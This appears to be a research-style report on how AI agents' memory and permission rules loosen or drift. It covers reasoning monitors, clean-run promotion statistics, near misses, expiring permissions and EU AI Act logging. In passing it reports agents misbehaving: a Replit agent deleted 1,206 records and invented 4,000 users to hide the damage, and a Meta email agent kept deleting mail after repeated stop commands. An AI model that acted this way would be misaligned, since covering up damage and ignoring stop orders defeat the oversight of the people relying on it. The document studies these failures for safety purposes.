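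Das and colleagues trained a monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning before its answer goes out. On a test set of traces from Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught 88.9% of failures caused by changes to memory. The monitor needs the model's full reasoning, which some companies hide, so the researchers had to leave out Grok 4.3.

Shao and colleagues also recommend keeping old versions of the agent's memory, testing each change before it goes live, and returning to an earlier version if something goes wrong. They didn't test these measures. A company could give the agent the same set of harmful requests after every 20 tasks, in a sandbox, without saving the results to its memory. The early decline in the experiments suggests that the first few tests would matter most.

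### From benchmarks to deployed agents

Most of these experiments measure what an agent does when someone asks it to do harm, but such requests may be rare at an ordinary company. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a memory raises the share of these that the agent carries out from 37% to 50%, as it did for GPT-4o on BrowserART. That adds 13 harmful actions per million requests. A separate gate, which the agents in the main experiments didn't have, might stop some of them.

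The refund problem arises from ordinary requests, so it could cause far more harm in total. In the invented shop, 18 of every 100 requests end in an unjustified refund. But the evidence for the problem comes from handwritten memories and simulated customers. Researchers still need to follow agents with real customers for several months, some with a memory and some without, and audit a random sample of their decisions.

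Liu and colleagues report some evidence that learning during use doesn't always make agents less safe. However, the agents they studied were absorbing other agents' posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and not a record of their own successes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists newer benchmarks such as RBI-Eval, which tests whether an agent's use of its memory is warranted, and a memory defence called MAPLE-Guard.

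A growing memory also makes the company's predictor less reliable. The log may show the same agent version all year, although the agent's behaviour has changed with every new memory entry. A harm rate measured in January, when the memory was empty, may be too low by June. The log should record which memory entries the agent retrieved before each action. If the harm rate rises, the company can check whether the harmful actions share any of these entries, and run the same tasks in a sandbox without those entries.

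## How permission rules loosen, tighten and get stuck

A company can change what an agent may do by editing its permission rules, without retraining a predictor or changing the agent's memory. A rule often starts as "ask a person first". Someone changes it to "run without asking" after a series of good outcomes, or to "block" after an accident. Each change is based on the log and also affects what the log will contain next.

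### Promotion after 100 clean runs

Suppose the company sorts its agents' riskier commands into 100 kinds. Half have a harm rate of 1% and half a rate of 0.1%, but the company doesn't know which are which. Each harmful command costs $1,000 and each review costs $2, so review saves money only when the harm rate is above 0.2%. Ideally, the company would keep reviewing the 50 kinds with the 1% rate and let the other 50 run without review.

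The gate requires reviewers to check the first 100 runs of each kind of command. In this example, the reviewers miss nothing. If they find a harmful command, the gate blocks that kind; otherwise, it lets that kind run freely from then on.

A kind with a 1% harm rate has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of 100 clean runs, so the company promotes about 18 of the 50 dangerous kinds. A kind with a 0.1% harm rate has about a 10% chance of causing at least one harm in 100 runs, so the company blocks about 5 of the 50 safer kinds. About 29% of the roughly 63 kinds it promotes are dangerous.

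If agents propose each kind of action 1,000 times a month, wrongly promoting one kind costs the company 8,000 dollars a month, because 10 harms cost 10,000 dollars and fewer reviews save 2,000. Wrongly blocking one kind costs only 1,000 dollars a month, again assuming that each block loses 2 dollars of work. But a wrong block is harder to correct, because a blocked kind produces no outcomes that could show that the block was wrong.

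A policy of blocking a kind of command permanently after one harm also gets stricter over time. A kind that causes harm in 0.1% of runs has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once within 1,000 runs and a 95% chance within 3,000. The policy would eventually block almost every useful kind of command.

### The same rule over many revisions

The company can avoid permanent blocks by sending a kind of action back to review after it causes harm and restarting its count of clean runs. But then every kind eventually passes, including the dangerous ones. One that causes harm in 1% of runs needs only 173 reviewed runs, on average, to produce 100 clean ones in a row.

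Once a kind is promoted, the company relies on complaints to notice harms. If complaints reveal one harm in ten, the dangerous kind runs unreviewed about 1,000 times, causing about 10 harms, before the company notices one and resumes review. After about 173 more runs, the kind is promoted again. In the long run, about 85% of its runs go unreviewed, compared with 99% for a kind that is ten times safer, so the policy barely distinguishes between them. If the company noticed every harm, that 85% would fall to 37%.

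The log gives a misleading picture of this cycle. During review, it shows that 1% of these commands are harmful, and reviewers stop all of them. After promotion, the harmful commands all run, but the log shows a rate of only 0.1% because nobody notices the rest. An analyst could conclude that the agent has become ten times safer and widen the rule from one folder to the whole project.

A clean record can also depend on the reviewers. Suppose they stop 80% of harmful commands, and the log counts only the harms that got past them. A kind of command with a 1% harm rate would then have a recorded rate of 0.2%, and its chance of 100 clean runs would rise from 37% to 82%. The company would be removing the reviewers because of a record they helped produce. To prevent this, the log should count each dangerous command that a reviewer stopped as a failure.

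Huang recounts how a coding agent from the software company Replit built up a short good record before it failed. An entrepreneur spent days building a prototype with the agent, which performed well enough for eight days, although the entrepreneur's trust was already fading. On the ninth day it deleted 1,206 records of executives and made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. Even if each day were an independent trial, eight days without a failure would be compatible with a 31% chance of failure per day.

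### Allow-rules that outlast their reasons

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written an allow-rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission checks. Both figures count people who have ever loosened a rule. They don't show how many later tightened one, or whether people loosened rules because the agent had a good record.

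Many of these rules cover far more than the commands that prompted them. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is practically equivalent because a script can delete files or send them elsewhere. These may be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with an allow-rule has one this broad, or only of users with rules, in which case about half do. A developer who allows every Python command after watching Python run 50 harmless tests has no evidence about most of what the rule permits.

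As soon as a user leaves auto mode, the broad rules it suspended apply again. A user who switches modes to get around one block may therefore also bring back a rule written months earlier.

### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

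Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action beforehand, which leaves newer users little need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, as experienced users do. That is plausible, but the most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can also come too late, after the command has run.

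The study doesn't show that good outcomes caused the change. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have needed a while to find the setting they preferred. People who disliked the agent probably never reached 750 sessions. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more interruptions. To test whether users respond to the agent's record, researchers would need to link each time a user changed the setting to the accidents that came before it.

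Another survey suggests that knowing about accidents doesn't make people approve agents' actions more carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

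Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate.

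These are people's own descriptions of their habits at one point in time, so they can't show anyone's rules loosening. The sample, which came from social media, referrals and a paid panel, isn't representative either, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had completed the survey too quickly. Still, only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The others would have to rely mostly on memory when deciding whether to loosen a rule.

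### Software that learns when to stop asking

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that revises its own permission rules. The agent records which commands the developer approves or rejects, along with edits and corrections to its plans, and uses this history to maintain written policies on when to ask for help. Its designers have not yet tested it with users but plan to study whether people rely on it too much or too little.

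An approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose an agent stops asking about a kind of command after ten approvals in a row. If its user catches dangerous commands as rarely as the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who caught 13.6% of them, a kind that is dangerous every time has a 23% chance of being approved all ten times. Once the agent stops asking, the user can no longer reject those commands, so the main source of corrections disappears. The agent could still learn useful preferences from approvals, such as which files a developer likes to edit personally, but it would need evidence about outcomes to learn which commands are safe.

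### Near misses that look like successes

Some runs end without harm only by luck. An agent might delete a database that had no backup until a colleague happened to make one an hour earlier. If the log recorded only "no harm", this deletion would look the same as one that was never risky.

People also tend to treat near misses like successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, a near miss or failure. The ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success, and both differed significantly from those after a failure. In further studies, people who had learned about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who hadn't. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.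 Dillon and Tinsley suggest that felt risk and calculated risk come from different mental processes.

Near misses don't always have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) describes when a near miss leads to complacency and when it leads to action, using cases such as hurricanes and a storm approaching an oil rig. The wording of a log entry may therefore matter, because "deleted the only copy, restored by chance" is more likely to alarm a manager than "completed".

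The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On several flights before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets. The engineers had not designed the seals to allow this, but the shuttles returned safely, and NASA and its contractor gradually came to accept the damage as a normal risk. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th, and 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12% per flight.

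Only part of this research applies to agents. A program that counts clean runs has no feeling of safety, but it makes the same error if its labels have no category for near misses. People who write allow-rules do have such feelings, and the gap between felt and calculated risk suggests that showing them a calculated risk may not change their choices. The shuttle engineers examined the damaged seals and argued about them, but a developer who has turned off the permission prompts may never see a warning sign, so permission rules can drift without anyone having to explain away an anomaly.

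Counting near misses would also provide evidence sooner. Suppose 1% of deletions of a certain kind remove something people need, but a spare copy happens to exist in nine out of ten of those cases, so the harm rate is 0.1%. Over 300 runs, the chance of seeing no harm is 74%, but the chance of seeing neither a harm nor a near miss is only 5%. However, someone has to find out why each deletion turned out well. If the data was saved by a backup that the company tests regularly, that was a safeguard working as intended, not luck.

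### The case for loosening

A good record is evidence of safety, though people sometimes read too much into it. In the example with 100 kinds of command, each kind starts with a 50% chance of being one of the dangerous ones. That chance falls to 29% after 100 clean runs and 6% after 300. After 300 clean runs, the expected harm rate is about 0.16%, below the 0.2% at which review becomes worthwhile, so the company would gain on average by promoting the kind at that point.

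This calculation depends on knowing which harm rates are possible. If many kinds had a harm rate of 0.5%, for instance, 22% of them would also pass a test that requires 300 clean runs, and the company would lose money on each one that passed. The calculation also depends on the company noticing harms and on no single accident costing more than expected.

Too much review is also risky, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Removing prompts for safe commands might improve the remaining reviews, but the study didn't test that.

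Lists of approved commands also take a lot of work to maintain. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, found curating them by hand tedious. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building his own substitute, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Vorwerck interviewed satisfied customers for Anthropic's own blog, so their accounts are better evidence that permission prompts are a burden than that removing them is safe.

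People may also supervise an agent less because it has improved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but the low catch rate among its testers supports it. The argument doesn't justify loosening a rule after a short run of luck.

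### Promoting on an upper bound

A safer test requires the highest plausible harm rate to be below the company's limit. By the rule of three, an upper bound of 0.2% takes 1,500 runs with no recorded harm, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000. If the company notices only half of all harms, it needs about twice as many runs. The table shows how likely a kind of action is to pass tests of different lengths when the company notices every harm.

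| True harm rate | 100 clean runs | 300 clean runs | 1,500 clean runs | 3,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.2% | 82% | 55% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 86% | 74% |

A test that requires 1,500 clean runs fails almost every kind of action with a 1% harm rate. But it also fails 78% of kinds with a 0.1% harm rate, which ought to run freely. Kinds that fail should therefore stay under review, where they continue to produce evidence. Blocking them would repeat the first policy's mistake.

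Reviewing 1,500 runs costs 3,000 dollars per kind. For a kind with a 0.1% harm rate, those reviews prevent harm worth about 1,500 dollars, so the test has a net cost of 1,500 dollars. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money, because a command that agents use 1,000 times a month can pass in six weeks, while one they use ten times a month would take more than 12 years. The company will be tempted to combine rare commands into larger groups, but then a group of mostly safe commands can pass even if one of them is dangerous.

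The runs should also come from many separate sessions, because commands in the same session tend to go wrong together.

### Looking at the data more than once

The test's 5% error rate applies when the company checks the record once, at a time it chose beforehand, but a kind that fails will probably get another chance. The upper bound can also reach 0.2% after about 2,370 runs with one harm, 3,150 with two or 3,880 with three. If the company checks at these three points as well as the original one, and promotes the kind as soon as it passes, a kind with a true harm rate of exactly 0.2% will be promoted about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

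Checking more often makes this worse, and so does restarting the count after every harm. With enough restarts, even a test that requires 3,000 clean runs in a row will eventually promote a kind of action whose harm rate is above the limit, although that may take hundreds of thousands of runs.

The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error among the planned checks. With four checks, each may have an error rate of 1.25%, so the first requires about 2,190 clean runs instead of 1,500. The extra 690 reviews cost about $1,400. The company also has to set the number of checks in advance and keep the failures in the record, which is difficult if several people can edit the rules.

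### Keeping some reviews after promotion

The company can keep reviewing a random share of the runs after promotion, so that the recorded harm rate doesn't fall just because nobody is checking. This is the counterpart of releasing a random sample of blocked actions, but it is less controversial because it adds a check where there would otherwise be none.

If the company reviews 5% of a promoted kind's 1,000 monthly runs, it pays 100 dollars a month for 50 reviews. For a kind with a 1% harm rate, reviewers would find the first harmful command after about 2,000 runs, and by then about 19 other harmful commands would have run without review. In the earlier example, complaints would reveal a problem sooner, after about 1,000 runs. But the company can't calculate a harm rate from complaints alone, because it doesn't know how many harms go unreported.

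The quality of these reviews matters more than their number. If the reviewers caught as few harmful commands as the paid testers did, the first discovery would take about 14,700 runs, or more than a year. A company with money for 50 quick approvals may learn more from ten careful audits in which someone checks what each command changed. Comparing old and new code may also help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who did this approved four types of sensitive action without close review less often than others did, though this doesn't prove that the habit made them more careful.

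### Permissions that expire

A rule can outlive the agent that earned it. The Security Autonomy Matrix, which the security specialist Lenny Zeltser presents in a post for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, deals with this by giving every permission an end date. The matrix is a table with one row per workflow. It separates five classes of action (read, write, send, spend and delete) and gives each class one of five levels of autonomy:

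- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.
- Supervised: the AI acts, but only after a person approves each action.
- Conditional: the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions.
- Independent: the AI acts alone and a person audits its actions afterwards.

Zeltser's main example is an agent that removes phishing messages from employees' mailboxes. The company might let it read mail independently but have a person approve every deletion. If the agent's record is good, the company can move it up a level. The company can also withdraw the permission, and it reconsiders the decision after a significant change to the agent's model or version, because the record belongs to the previous version.

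In the row for each workflow, the company also records what would make it withdraw the permission, such as the agent removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. A fixed number like this limits the total damage, but it is stricter for agents that remove more messages. If 0.1% of removals are mistakes, an agent that removes 3,000 messages a quarter has an 80% chance of making at least two mistakes, while one that removes 300 has a 4% chance. To judge the agent's reliability, the company should use a rate with an upper bound, and it could keep the fixed number as a separate limit on damage.

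When permissions expire with each new version, frequent releases leave little time to use them. Suppose a new model comes out every two months and a kind of command needs six weeks of review to pass the test. The permission then lasts only about two weeks before the company has to start again. The company could shorten the test by running the new version on logged situations in a sandbox, or by counting part of the old record if the two versions behave alike. Both options have the problems of using old logs to judge a new agent.

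An end date also protects people who have forgotten what they allowed. According to Mint, Matt Robb realised he had chosen "Always" only after Meta's agent Muse had sold his keyboard. A permission that expired after a month would have led to another prompt, giving him a chance to reconsider. But more prompts cause more fatigue, so short expiry periods make the most sense for the few permissions that could lead to serious damage.

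A company can sometimes avoid the choice by making the action reversible. Zeltser suggests that the phishing agent move messages to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. The agent can then handle routine removals alone, because a mistake does little harm. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, in more than half of the responses they asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

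### Prohibitions that no record can loosen

The company can decide in advance that no record will be good enough to loosen the rules on some actions. Claude Code's hard denials, such as the one on sending secrets outside, work this way, and organisations can add their own. Nuro's engineers use their settings to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. At Garner Health, Magnussen has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vorwerck describes the classifier as making its judgements within these limits.

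The software around the agent should enforce a prohibition like this, because the agent may lose an instruction given to it directly. Huang describes a Meta researcher who told her email agent to suggest deletions but not act until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. It kept deleting them after she sent several commands to stop, until she shut the process down manually.

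A fixed prohibition, like any other permanent block, produces no evidence that it is unnecessary. A company that forbids all recursive deletes will also stop agents from clearing out build folders. Users who leave auto mode to get round a prohibition lose the classifier's protection for everything else they do in the other mode, so long lists of prohibitions could make a company less safe. Prohibitions are best suited to actions that cause severe and irreversible harm and that agents seldom need, because blocking them disrupts little work and no realistic number of clean runs could show that they are safe.

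### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs and control feedback loops. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring how it operates in use. For remote biometric identification, the logs must include at least certain details, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

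According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input ...". They must also take appropriate measures against any of these feedback loops that remain.

Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. An agent that screens job applications would probably be covered, while one that writes ordinary business software generally wouldn't. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience.

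The amendment also postponed these duties. According to the trade federation Leaseurope, stand-alone high-risk systems will have to comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley says the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Parliament and Council cite delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight as reasons for the changes.

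A log could satisfy Article 12 and still be useless for revising a permission rule, because the article doesn't mention the probability with which a gate allowed an action or require anyone to find out whether the action later caused harm. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that common logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough for compliance when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures in such work to breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which these logs don't capture. This is the paper's interpretation, and regulators may accept less.

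The feedback clause seems to cover a predictor that retrains automatically on its own gate's decisions. But it may not apply if a manager reads the log every month and edits the permission rules by hand, because the software itself hasn't learned anything. The manager's edits can still determine which outcomes appear in the next month's log.
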